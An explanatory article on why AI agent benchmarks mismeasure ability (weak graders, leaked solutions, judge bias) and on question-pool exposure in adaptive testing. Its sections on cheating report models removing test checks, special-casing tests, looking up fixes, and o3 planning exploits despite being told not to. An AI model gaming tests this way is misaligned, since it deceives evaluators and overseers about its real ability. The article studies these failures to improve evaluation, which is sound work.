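An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Each item in an agent evaluation has instructions, an environment and a marking program. The environment is a computer system with files, software and sometimes an internet connection. The marking program checks the result and determines whether the agent passes.

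SWE-bench is a typical example. Its items are real bugs that programmers have already fixed in open-source software. The agent receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. The marking program then runs tests the agent has not seen, and the agent passes only if its code passes all of them.

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer with one comparison to the key, but a program that marks software can test only some of what the software should do, and it usually runs the same tests every time. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set two requirements for such tasks. An agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability being measured, and the marking program should report success if and only if the agent has completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven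 broke the first requirement and seven broke the second.

### The score for doing nothing

One of those benchmarks, τ-bench, tests agents on customer requests, for example at an airline. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The marking program counts such a task as a success if the agent changes nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty replies scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%.

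An empty agent is like a blind guesser on a multiple-choice test. Evaluators can calculate the guesser's score from the number of options, but they have to run the empty agent to learn its score. The options-only condition is a similar baseline, because it withholds the question, which a test-taker should need.

Reporting scores separately for possible and impossible requests would be more informative, since the empty agent scores zero on the first and 100% on the second. Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score would not correct the results, because an agent earns all 38 points only if it refuses every impossible request. The GPT-4o agent scored 35% overall, so it must have failed some of those tasks, and its score could be almost any mixture of correct refusals and completed requests.

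In another 2% of the airline tasks, the program looks for a piece of text anywhere in the reply, so a trivial agent that copied out the whole database would pass. Evaluators should therefore also test an agent that returns everything it can find.

NIST, the US standards institute, describes how researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no model could pass honestly, so every pass was evidence of cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases.

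### Checks that accept wrong work

WebArena tests agents on websites. According to the blog post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, one agent had to calculate how long a route takes and answered "45 + 8 minutes". WebArena marked this correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes.

A check can use random inputs and still miss errors. KernelBench tests whether agents can write fast programs for graphics chips. It runs each program on arrays of random numbers and compares the output with that of a correct program. Zhu and colleagues found that the benchmark varied the numbers but never the shape of the arrays or their layout in memory. It therefore passed programs that would have failed on other arrays, which overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Random inputs can also be uninformative. For example, one common operation turns every negative number into zero. If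 all the inputs are negative, a program that always outputs zero will pass, however many random numbers the evaluator draws.

Sometimes the program checks for a side effect of success. In CVE-Bench, agents must exploit a specific software weakness, and the program checks for results such as a server going down. Hamin and Edelman searched old test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. In 4.8% of the logs from an internal version of CVE-Bench, agents had passed by cheating, for instance by overloading the server instead of exploiting the weakness. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 engineer-vetted items, CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five items by removing checks from the code or adding special cases for the tests.

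A few weak tests can make a leaderboard's rankings wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which agents could pass 5.2% of the items on SWE-bench Verified with incorrect fixes, which made 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard wrong.

### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its engineers had reviewed 138 items that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 items (16% of the full set). The 59.4% rate does not apply to the other items, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard.

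Most of the faults made correct work fail. In 35.5% of the reviewed items, the tests required details that the description did not give, such as the name of a new function. In 18.8%, they tested for features that the description did not mention.

Overly strict tests lower most scores, but they also favour a model that has seen the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that looked almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that was not in the description, and the model recalled the software's release notes in its reasoning. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some items. New test values would not solve this problem, because the tests would still require the same unstated parameter name.

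OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that an automated review had flagged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public items as broken, while human reviewers had identified 249. In one item, according to The Decoder, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two. Other tests checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

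### Answers within reach

When evaluators build test items from past events, the solutions already exist. The fix for an old bug is usually on the web, and the agent's copy of the code may even include the later history containing the fix. Hamin and Edelman call the use of such material "solution contamination". It differs from training data contamination because the agent finds the answer during the test, so even a model that finished training before the test existed can do it.

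CAISI found this in only 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% of those from SWE-bench Verified. These are lower bounds for models up to GPT-5. Later studies found far more on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a study by Cursor, which sells a coding tool. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the fix in 63% of the items it solved. When Cursor removed the code's history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

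The 63% overstates how much of the score depended on looking things up. It amounts to about 55 of the model's 87 points, but blocking access lowered the score by only 14 points, so Opus 4.8 Max could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those items by itself. The estimate is rough because the restrictions may also have blocked some legitimate uses of the web.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a separate repair of the same benchmark that also blocked leaks. For one model, 186 passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. Ordinary variation between runs would have produced similar numbers of changes in each direction.

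In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They used models to judge whether each pass was legitimate, and counted a violation only if the agent had deliberately used a method that could affect its mark. They did not count an agent that put correct tests in the wrong file and passed anyway, because the fault lay in the marking. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of tasks with at least one violation varied greatly.

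| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The recent fall in violations may mean that the newest models are less inclined to look for answers. But Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the code's history or the internet, so some models may have had fewer chances to cheat. A difference in tasks explains little of the fall among Anthropic's models, since Fable 5 had violations in 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

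### Does it help to forbid cheating?

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that instructions alone do little. METR, which tests AI models independently, found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. Agents could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which may have given them the idea of bypassing it and made that easier to do. METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks were harder and that the agents ran on different supporting software.

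On another task, METR tried telling o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, or telling it not to cheat, but o3 still planned to cheat in most attempts. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention. It answered "no" every time, so it had not simply misunderstood the task.

Training may teach this behaviour. Developers use marking programs to reward models during training as well as to test them, so a model that exploits a flaw in the program is rewarded for cheating. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early run in which 43% of the rewarded attempts on a set of coding tasks used solutions left in the environment. The developers then removed the leaks they had found.

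For measurement, the evaluator's purpose matters more than the model's motives. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, even if the instructions did not forbid it. When an agent looks up a fix, its score measures how well it searches, even if an employer might want it to do exactly that. Models that kept to the spirit of the task then look worse in comparison.

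### Judges with preferences

Where no program can check the work, evaluators often have a model judge it, for example by choosing the better of two replies. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that strong judges agree with people more than 80% of the time on open-ended conversations. It also cites a study showing that judges' verdicts depend on the position of a reply, its wordiness and the order of the marking criteria.

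Judging each pair of replies twice, with the order swapped, cancels the effect of position, just as rotating the options does on a multiple-choice test. Randomizing the order cancels it on average. Neither method removes a preference for longer replies or the effect of text designed to mislead the judge, because length and wording move with the reply. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every request. It won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, even after the benchmark's correction for length, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench. Unlike the empty agent on τ-bench, the null model used a reply that researchers had designed to win, so its score measures how far someone could manipulate the judge. The score of a blank reply would be a better counterpart of the chance level.

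### How common are these flaws?

Several audits in 2026 each covered many benchmarks, though they measured different things. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent study ten benchmarks and look for ways to score without doing the tasks. The agent found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten, including SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, a test of using desktop computers. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one flaw that affects the whole benchmark can be enough for a near-perfect score.

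Two other audits asked frontier models to cheat on command-line tasks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (June 2026) reports that the models could cheat on 16% of 1,968 tasks.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026) reports a figure of 22% of 1,860 tasks. The models in that audit could not see the marking code, which may be why these shares are so much lower than those of Wang, Li and colleagues, whose auditing agent studied it first. All three audits measure what a benchmark permits, and agents may cheat much less often when nobody has asked them to.

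Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had a model look for faults of every kind in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of them, including unclear instructions and environments that lacked necessary software. The rate was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%, and highest in tests of AI safety, at 42.2%, where marking often relies on model judges. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 reported major faults, so some reports are false alarms. Removing the faulty items raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10%. The faults had made these two benchmarks harder overall, which can hide items that are too easy to pass.

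### What fresh values can and cannot fix

If an agent can see the tests, it can write code that returns the expected outputs without doing the calculation. Hidden tests with different values defeat this, because the cue was a fixed set of numbers. They are less reliable against code that is wrong only in some cases. Suppose that a faulty program fails on a share f of the inputs that the marking program can generate. The probability that n random tests all miss the fault is

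(1 − f)ⁿ

If a program fails on 1% of the inputs that the generator produces, 100 tests miss the fault 37% of the time, and 1,000 tests almost never miss it. But if the program fails only on inputs that the generator never produces, more tests make no difference. This was the problem with KernelBench, where the evaluators needed to vary the shape and layout of the arrays.

Hidden tests may also add little to other ways of catching cheats. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems on which cheating was easy. A model judge detected clear cases very effectively, and hidden tests improved detection only minimally. Hidden tests still have the advantage of withholding the mark automatically.

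Secret strings are another kind of fixed value. In Cybench, the agent submits a string called a flag to prove that it has solved a challenge. Every model CAISI examined tried to guess at least one flag, and none succeeded. Some found flags online, because the challenges came from past competitions. A new flag for each run would make the published one useless, but an agent could still follow a published walkthrough. A new flag also would not help if the agent could read it somewhere, as happened when CAISI accidentally left a solution in a configuration file.

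### Removing the answer

Evaluators who find a leak usually block the route the agent took, but the same information may be available elsewhere. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked access to the code's history and confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test was still in the environment, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. They recommend testing each repair with new attempts as well as with the original exploit.

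Wang, Li and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. After one round of repairs, the original exploits almost always failed, but when the auditing agent tried again, only four benchmarks had become much harder to exploit. These four separated the agent better from the marking program. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable, and the auditor could exploit none in two of them. Repairs to the other benchmarks were easy to get around because the agent could still interfere with the system that marked it. Those benchmarks need to be redesigned so that the agent can't interfere with the marking.

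Isolation can also prevent legitimate work. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software, so it now runs coding tests offline and allows selected sites in cybersecurity tests. When Luo and colleagues blocked the internet in a task about modelling a robot, only one of nine new attempts passed, but it did so honestly, which showed that the task was still possible. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the code's history and blocking the sites that host fixes, and warns that these measures may not be complete.

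### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators cannot foresee every flaw, so they also need to read the record of what the agent did. Models can do most of this reading, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that they do it more reliably when they have the intended solution for comparison. Models still miss some cases. METR checked one set of runs both with a model and by inspecting unusually high scores. Both methods found the same two instances of cheating, but the model also found two that the score inspection missed, and it missed one that the inspection found.

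CAISI suggests discarding runs that break the rules or marking them as failures. Marking them as failures discourages cheating, but it can badly understate an agent's ability. If Cursor had failed Opus 4.8 Max on every SWE-Bench Pro item where it looked up the fix, the model would have scored about 32%, compared with 73.0% when it could not look up the fixes. To measure ability, evaluators should rerun those items in a sealed environment.

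## How quickly does a secret pool of questions become known?

A secret pool of questions can become known within weeks. In 1994, about 20 employees of a test-preparation company were able to memorize much of a computerized admission test, partly because the program kept choosing the same questions. Testing agencies now use their questions more evenly, which slows such leaks. The problem is worse with AI models, because a developer that runs its own model can keep a copy of everything the evaluator sends.

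### How Kaplan's staff memorized the GRE

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is an American admission test for graduate schools. In November 1993 its maker, ETS, introduced a version in which a computer chose each question based on the answers so far. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), ETS offered the paper version only four times a year, with different questions each time, but ran the computer version almost every day without completely changing the questions, so early test-takers could pass questions on to later ones.

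ETS used a single pool of questions until the end of September 1994 and then replaced it with a second, although it had told a New York State Senate committee that May that it used many pools at once. Motz (1997), the judge in a later lawsuit, recounts this in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*. Kaplan, the largest American test-preparation company, sent a few employees to take the test in August and three more between late October and mid-November. These three did not see the August questions, because ETS had changed the pool, but their questions overlapped heavily with one another's. Kaplan then sent 15 more employees within a few weeks and compiled a list of about 200 questions.

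Kaplan estimated that its staff had gathered 70% to 80% of the questions on the test, though each had taken it only once. Motz thought Kaplan had arguably overstated the problem. But when ETS's president allegedly suggested that the questions on Kaplan's list were old, two more Kaplan employees took the test and found the same questions still in use.

An ETS test designer had foreseen this. According to *ETS and Test Cheating*, an article by FairTest, which campaigns against the misuse of tests, the designer warned that limiting how often items appear could never rule out a group pooling what its members had memorized. ETS's president later conceded in a deposition that one or two good memorizers could have given a later test-taker a substantial advantage.

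ETS suspended the test for the last week of December 1994, offered it on fewer dates in 1995 and began rotating its question pools. It also sued Kaplan for copying the questions. Viadero (1998), in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*, reports that Kaplan paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorize and reproduce ETS questions again.

The change of pool in October 1994 had made the August questions useless, so rotation does work against a list already in circulation, but only until people memorize the new pool. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) describes students in China, South Korea and Taiwan who took the computer test and then posted memorized questions on websites. The test still reused its questions and ran six days a week. An unknown number of students used the posted questions to raise their verbal scores dramatically.

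### Why an adaptive test overuses a few items

A test that chooses each item according to the earlier answers is called adaptive. Most adaptive tests rely on item response theory, which predicts the chance that a particular test-taker will answer a particular item correctly. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing*, give one of its most widely used formulas:

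P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. The last value, c, is the chance that someone with very low ability gets the item right, for instance by guessing. If c is 0.25 and ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 0.25 + 0.75/2, or 62.5%.

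Test makers estimate a, b and c for each item from earlier answers. The adaptive test then works as follows:

1. Assume that the test-taker has average ability.
2. Calculate how much each unused item would reveal about someone of that ability.
3. Give the most informative item.
4. Update the estimate of ability from the answer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the test reaches a fixed length or the estimate is precise enough.

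Adaptive testing saves time because strong test-takers don't have to answer easy questions and weak ones don't have to guess at hard ones. The adaptive GRE was about half as long as the paper version.

The procedure overuses some items because it favors those with the most information, which depends heavily on discrimination. For an item that nobody can guess (c = 0), the information is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the discrimination and P is the test-taker's chance of success. Information is highest when that chance is even, and it rises with the square of the discrimination. If two items both match the test-taker's ability, one with a discrimination of 2 is four times as informative as one with a discrimination of 1. The procedure picks the more discriminating item whenever it can and may never use the other. Everyone also starts with the same estimated ability, so without some randomization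 they all get the same first item.

van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, observe that real adaptive tests hardly use most of their items. A pool of several hundred questions may then be no more secure than a much smaller one.

### Exposure rates and overlap

Testing agencies track this with two numbers. An item's exposure rate is the share of sittings in which it appears. The test overlap rate is the average share of items that two sittings have in common.

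Suppose that each sitting uses k items from a pool of n, and that item i has the exposure rate r_i. The exposure rates must add up to k, so their average is k/n however the program chooses the items. Now take one item at random from one sitting. It is item i with probability r_i/k, and another sitting also includes item i with probability r_i. Adding up over the whole pool gives

overlap = Σ r_i² / k

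The average of the squared rates equals their variance, S², plus the square of their average. Σ r_i² is therefore n × (S² + (k/n)²), and

overlap = (n/k) × S² + k/n

Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999) derived this result in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate* by counting the shared items in every pair of sittings. It holds when there are many sittings. The second term, k/n, is the overlap that remains if the test uses every item equally often. The first term is the extra overlap from using some items more than others.

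Chen and colleagues checked the formula on 7,000 simulated sittings of a mathematics test, each with 20 items from a pool of 360. With no controls, the variance of the exposure rates was 0.01376, so the overlap was 18 × 0.01376 + 0.056, or about 30%.

| How the program chose items | Share of pool never used | Highest exposure rate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative item | 61% | 100% | 30.3% |
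| Most informative, with a fixed mix of topics | 63% | 57% | 25.9% |
| Fixed mix of topics and Sympson-Hetter control | 22% | 21% | 9.7% |
| At random | 0% | 6% | 5.6% |

The simulation had equal numbers of test-takers at seven levels of ability. Real test-takers cluster around the average, so they would probably share more items than the simulated ones did. In 1998, Way recommended that overlap in college admission tests not exceed 15%.

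### Controls on exposure

The simplest control chooses items partly at random. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) describes an early version that picks the first item at random from the five most informative, the second from the four most informative, and so on until it always picks the most informative one. The "randomesque" method draws from a group of the same size throughout the test. Both methods make the next item harder to predict, but neither limits how often a very informative item appears.

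The Sympson-Hetter method, from 1985, sets such a limit. It treats choosing an item and giving it to the test-taker as separate events:

P(given) = P(selected) × P(given once selected)

The first probability on the right depends on the pool and the test-takers, but the testing agency can set the second. Suppose that the agency wants no item to appear in more than 20% of sittings, and that the program would select a certain item in 80% of them. The agency sets the item's chance of being given once selected to 0.25, because 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. The full procedure has four steps:

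1. Simulate many sittings and record how often the program selects each item.
2. Lower the second probability for every item that exceeds the ceiling.
3. Simulate again, because blocking popular items makes the program select others more often, and adjust until the rates settle.
4. In the real test, draw a random number each time the program selects an item. If the number is too high, block the item for the rest of that sitting and consider the next best one.

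van der Linden and Veldkamp call the simulations tedious and time-consuming. They propose deciding before each sitting which items are eligible, with probabilities that the program updates as it goes. If an item has appeared in 30% of sittings and the ceiling is 20%, its chance of being eligible falls by a third. In a trial with a pool from the American law school admission test, this kept the exposure rates under control with hardly any loss of accuracy.

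Stratified selection reduces the overuse of highly discriminating items by saving them for the end of the test. The agency sorts the pool by discrimination and uses the least discriminating items first. Highly discriminating items are most useful when their difficulty is close to the test-taker's ability, which the program hasn't yet estimated at the start. Some items can still appear too often, so later versions combine this method with Sympson-Hetter or temporarily withdraw items that exceed the ceiling.

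A recent method makes every choice random. Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026), in *S2A3*, describe a system for the Duolingo English Test, an online language examination, that gives each item a chance of selection proportional to

w × (information)^β

where w is a weight that holds back popular items and β controls how strongly the program favours informative ones. With equal weights, an item twice as informative as another is twice as likely to appear when β is 1, eight times as likely when β is 3, and no more likely when β is 0. In 100,000 simulated sittings, the highest exposure rate was between 1.09% and 1.24%, slightly above the target of 1%. Many important tests accept about 20%. The estimates of ability had correlations of 0.83 to 0.90 with the true values, but every version in the simulation had exposure control, so the results don't show how much accuracy the control cost.

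A low ceiling on exposure rates requires a large pool. The items' exposure rates add up to k, the number of items on each test, so a 100-item test with a ceiling of 1% needs a pool of at least 10,000 items.

### Why a larger pool is not enough

Chen and colleagues also report results from an earlier simulation by Chang with 30 items per sitting. The last row of the table is calculated from k/n.

| Control | Overlap with 360 items | Overlap with 720 items |
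|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 34.0% |
| Random choice among the best items, at the start only | 36.4% | 33.6% |
| Sympson-Hetter | 10.4% | 10.3% |
| Separate limits for each level of ability | 8.9% | 5.9% |
| Equal use of every item | 8.3% | 4.2% |

Without controls, doubling the pool made little difference to the overlap, because the program kept choosing the most informative items and left most of the new ones unused. If it had used every item equally, the overlap would have halved. Under Sympson-Hetter, the ceiling on each item's use stayed the same when the pool doubled, so the program could use the most informative items as often as before. To benefit from a larger pool, an agency also has to lower the ceiling.

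Wainer (2000), in *Rescuing Computerized Testing by Breaking Zipf's Law*, similarly concluded that under the exposure controls of the time, the pool would have to grow exponentially for security to increase linearly, which no testing agency could afford.

Two test-takers can also see nearly the same items even when the average overlap is low. Under Sympson-Hetter with 720 items, the average overlap was 10.3%, but one pair of simulated test-takers shared 25 of their 30 items. People of similar ability get similar sets of items, and friends who prepare together may well have similar ability. Separate exposure limits for each ability level lowered the largest overlap to 15 items.

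### How much can a group of thieves learn?

In *Hypergeometric Family and Item Overlap Rates in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Chang and Zhang (2002) extended the calculation from pairs to groups of any size. They proved that if every item is equally likely to appear, the number of shared items follows the hypergeometric family of distributions, which describes random draws without replacement. With 100 items per sitting and a pool of 1,000, two test-takers share 10 items on average, and usually between 4 and 16. Three test-takers have only one item in common on average. An agency can compare its own test's overlap with these figures to see how far the test is from using all items equally.

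Thieves care more about how many different items they can collect. Suppose that each thief remembers 10 of the 100 items, or 1% of the pool. If every item is equally likely to appear and to be remembered, m thieves together know

1 − 0.99^m

of the pool on average. They need about 105 sittings to learn 65% of it. Kaplan did far better with about 20 people, probably because the adaptive GRE used so few of its items.

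*Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Yi, Zhang and Chang, 2006) found that organized theft could do very severe damage, especially when the thieves took the test soon after a pool came into use. An early theft helps everyone who takes the test until the agency replaces the pool. Of the three selection methods in the study, choosing the most informative item with Sympson-Hetter control was the most vulnerable, probably because it limits how often each popular item appears but still leaves a group of items that appear much more often than the rest. Thieves who learn that group know much of every later test.

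Leaks also damage an adaptive test more than an ordinary one, because the items that leak first tend to be the most discriminating, which have the most influence on the estimate of ability.

### When the test-taker is a model

Testing a model once can expose every question on the test. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the full text of each question and can keep it, whereas a person who takes an exam remembers only a few questions. The developer may promise to delete the questions, but the evaluator has little way to check. If the evaluator can run the model on its own computers, as with models whose weights are public, it does not have to send the questions to the developer.

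Consider a pool of 1,000 items from which the evaluator draws a random form of 100 for each sitting. Any two forms share 10% of their items on average, which is the minimum in Chen and colleagues' formula. After m sittings, the developer has seen

1 − (1 − 100/1,000)^m

of the next form on average. After ten sittings this is 65%, as much as 105 human thieves could learn in the earlier example.

The next table compares this pool with two others. In the uneven pool, 200 popular items each appear in 40% of sittings and the other 800 each appear in 2.5%, so a form still has 100 items.

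| Earlier sittings | 1,000 items, equal use | 1,000 items, uneven use | 10,000 items, equal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 33% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 64% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 84% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 88% | 18% |

With uneven use, three sittings reveal as much of the next form as ten sittings do with equal use.

Seeing an item helps a developer only if the model learns the answer. The evaluator doesn't send the answer key, but the developer can have people or a stronger model work out the answers and then add them to the training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the items by itself and has learned the answers to the 65% it has seen. It will score about 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.60, or 86%. A developer could also train a model on test items by accident, if its training data includes saved conversations that contain them.

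Only sittings by the same developer count towards these figures, unless developers share items or someone publishes them. If ten developers each test one model, each has seen 10% of the next form. A developer that tests every version of its model uses up the pool much faster.

An evaluator with few sittings can also do better than drawing forms at random by dividing the pool of 1,000 into ten forms with no items in common. A developer could then test ten models without seeing any item twice. The 10% minimum doesn't apply here, because it assumes many more sittings than separate forms. The items that one developer has seen are still new to the others. Comparing models tested on different forms requires some care, which the next section explains.

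After ten sittings the developer has seen the whole pool, so the evaluator needs 100 new items for each further sitting. As mentioned earlier, each item costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, so each new set would cost at least $10,000 and could cost several hundred thousand.

### Overlap in adaptive tests of models

Li, Tang and colleagues built ATLAS, an adaptive test for language models (*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They estimated the difficulty, discrimination and lower limit (c) of each item from the answers of more than 3,000 models, then tested several hundred others. Every model gets the same first item, and ATLAS chooses each later item at random from the five most informative. It stops when the estimate of ability is precise enough. At its strictest setting, the average number of items needed ranged from 41 to 89 across the five main tests.

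| Test | Items in pool | Average items per model | Minimum overlap (k/n) | Actual overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 6.7% | 18.2% |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 10.6% | 19.2% |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 5.4% | 21.3% |

Li and colleagues describe the overlap as low. It is much lower than the 100% of a fixed test, but on HellaSwag it is about 15 times what it would be if every item were used equally often. They also report an average exposure rate of 3.86% for HellaSwag, but the average over the whole pool must be k/n, or 0.7%. Their figure probably leaves out the items that no model received. If so, ATLAS used only about 1,060 of the 5,600 items.

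A small pool gives ATLAS few items to choose from. Li and colleagues also divided MMLU by subject, and the college chemistry pool had 77 items. At the strictest setting, ATLAS gave every model all 77. At the loosest, it gave each model about 18, and two models still shared 42% of their items on average.

All of the items come from public benchmarks, but these figures show how an adaptive test would use a private pool. The overlap between two models from the same developer may be higher than the average, because a developer's new model is often close in ability to its last one and an adaptive test would tend to give it many of the same items. Limits for each level of ability would help, as they reduced the largest overlaps in Chang's simulations.

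### Holding items back and replacing them

Most AI benchmarks are not adaptive and give every model the same items. This means k equals n in the formula, so the overlap is 100%, and a single run on a developer's servers exposes every item. Benchmark makers therefore rely mainly on keeping some items unpublished. Zhang and colleagues did not release GSM1k when they first reported its results, and SWE-Bench Pro has both public and private items.

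Keeping test questions off the web keeps them out of ordinary training data, but it doesn't hide them from a developer whose model has been tested on them. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles unrelated to the ARC science test, therefore has two hidden sets. The organizers use one to test commercial models that run on outside servers, and accept that it may leak. They keep the other for competition entries that run offline on computers the organizers control.

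Other benchmarks, such as LiveBench, regularly replace old items with new ones. A fixed schedule is simple, but it can replace items needlessly if developers rarely take the test, or too slowly if they take it often. In the example with 1,000 items, replacing a random 100 after each sitting would retire only about 10 of the 100 that the developer had just seen. An evaluator who records which items each developer has seen can retire those instead.

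A developer can still learn what the items are like, or use published scores to work out which changes raise them. A later section covers both.

### Spotting items that have leaked

Testing agencies also look for signs that an item has become known. The basic method compares the share of recent test-takers who got the item right with the share that item response theory predicts from their ability. If the difference keeps growing, the agency withdraws the item. *Sequential Detection of Compromised Items Using Response Times in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Choe, Zhang and Chang, 2018) adds the time people take to answer, since someone who has seen a question before will often answer it quickly.

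This method has several weaknesses. It needs a run of answers after the leak, so some people will have benefited before it detects the leak. If many items have leaked, they raise the ability estimates that the predictions depend on, so success on a leaked item looks normal. A real change in the test-takers' ability could also affect the results, a problem that Cao (2017) investigated with simulations.

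All of these are harder to deal with when models take the test. Hundreds of people may answer each item on a large examination in a month, but an evaluator may test only a few new models in that time. New models are usually better than old ones, so we would expect the success rate to rise even without a leak. Response times are also less useful, because they depend on the developer's hardware and on how long the model reasons.

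A better check is to test the same model on some items that its developer has seen and some new ones of similar difficulty. A leak should raise the score only on the first group. Suppose each group has 100 items and the model would solve 60% of each group without a leak. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 7 percentage points, so the evaluator would usually miss an advantage of less than about 14 points. With 1,000 items in each group, the evaluator could detect an advantage of about 4 points but would use up 1,000 new items.

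## Can models sit different random tests and still be compared?

Models can sit different random tests and still be compared, but less precisely than if they had sat the same one. In a typical case, an evaluator needs about 2.5 times as many items to reach the same precision. Drawing the tests by quota and sharing some items between them both reduce the number of extra items needed. Scoring by item response theory does too, provided the evaluator already knows how hard each item is for the models in question.

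### Drawing a form

A purely random draw can produce a lopsided test form, with too much geometry or too many easy items. Test makers therefore start from a blueprint, a list of quotas for content and difficulty. A blueprint for a 100-item mathematics form might require 50 algebra and 50 geometry items, with 15 easy, 25 medium and 10 hard ones in each group. A program then draws items at random within each quota. In linear-on-the-fly testing, the program draws a new form for every sitting. "Linear" means that a test-taker's answers don't affect which items come next, as they would in an adaptive test.

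Difficulty quotas require knowing how hard the items are. In educational testing, developers try out new items on a representative sample of people before using them (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). An AI evaluator can try out new items on open-weight models, which keeps the items secret.

Automated test assembly replaces the random draw with a search for the items that best meet the blueprint, which often includes a target for how precisely the form should measure at each level of ability. If every form meets the same targets, an agency can use one pass mark for all of them without adjusting scores. But the search keeps choosing the same items. Lin (2010), in *Controlling Test Overlap Rate in Automated Assembly of Multiple Equivalent Test Forms*, warns that without a control on reuse, the forms would share almost all their items. Lin tested a control that checks how often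 earlier forms used an item before adding it to a new one. In most conditions this reduced the overlap to an acceptable level, and the forms still met their quotas and remained equivalent.

Quotas can increase overlap even when the draw is random. If a form of m items takes m_j of the C_j items in category j, two forms share on average

(1/m) × Σ m_j² / C_j

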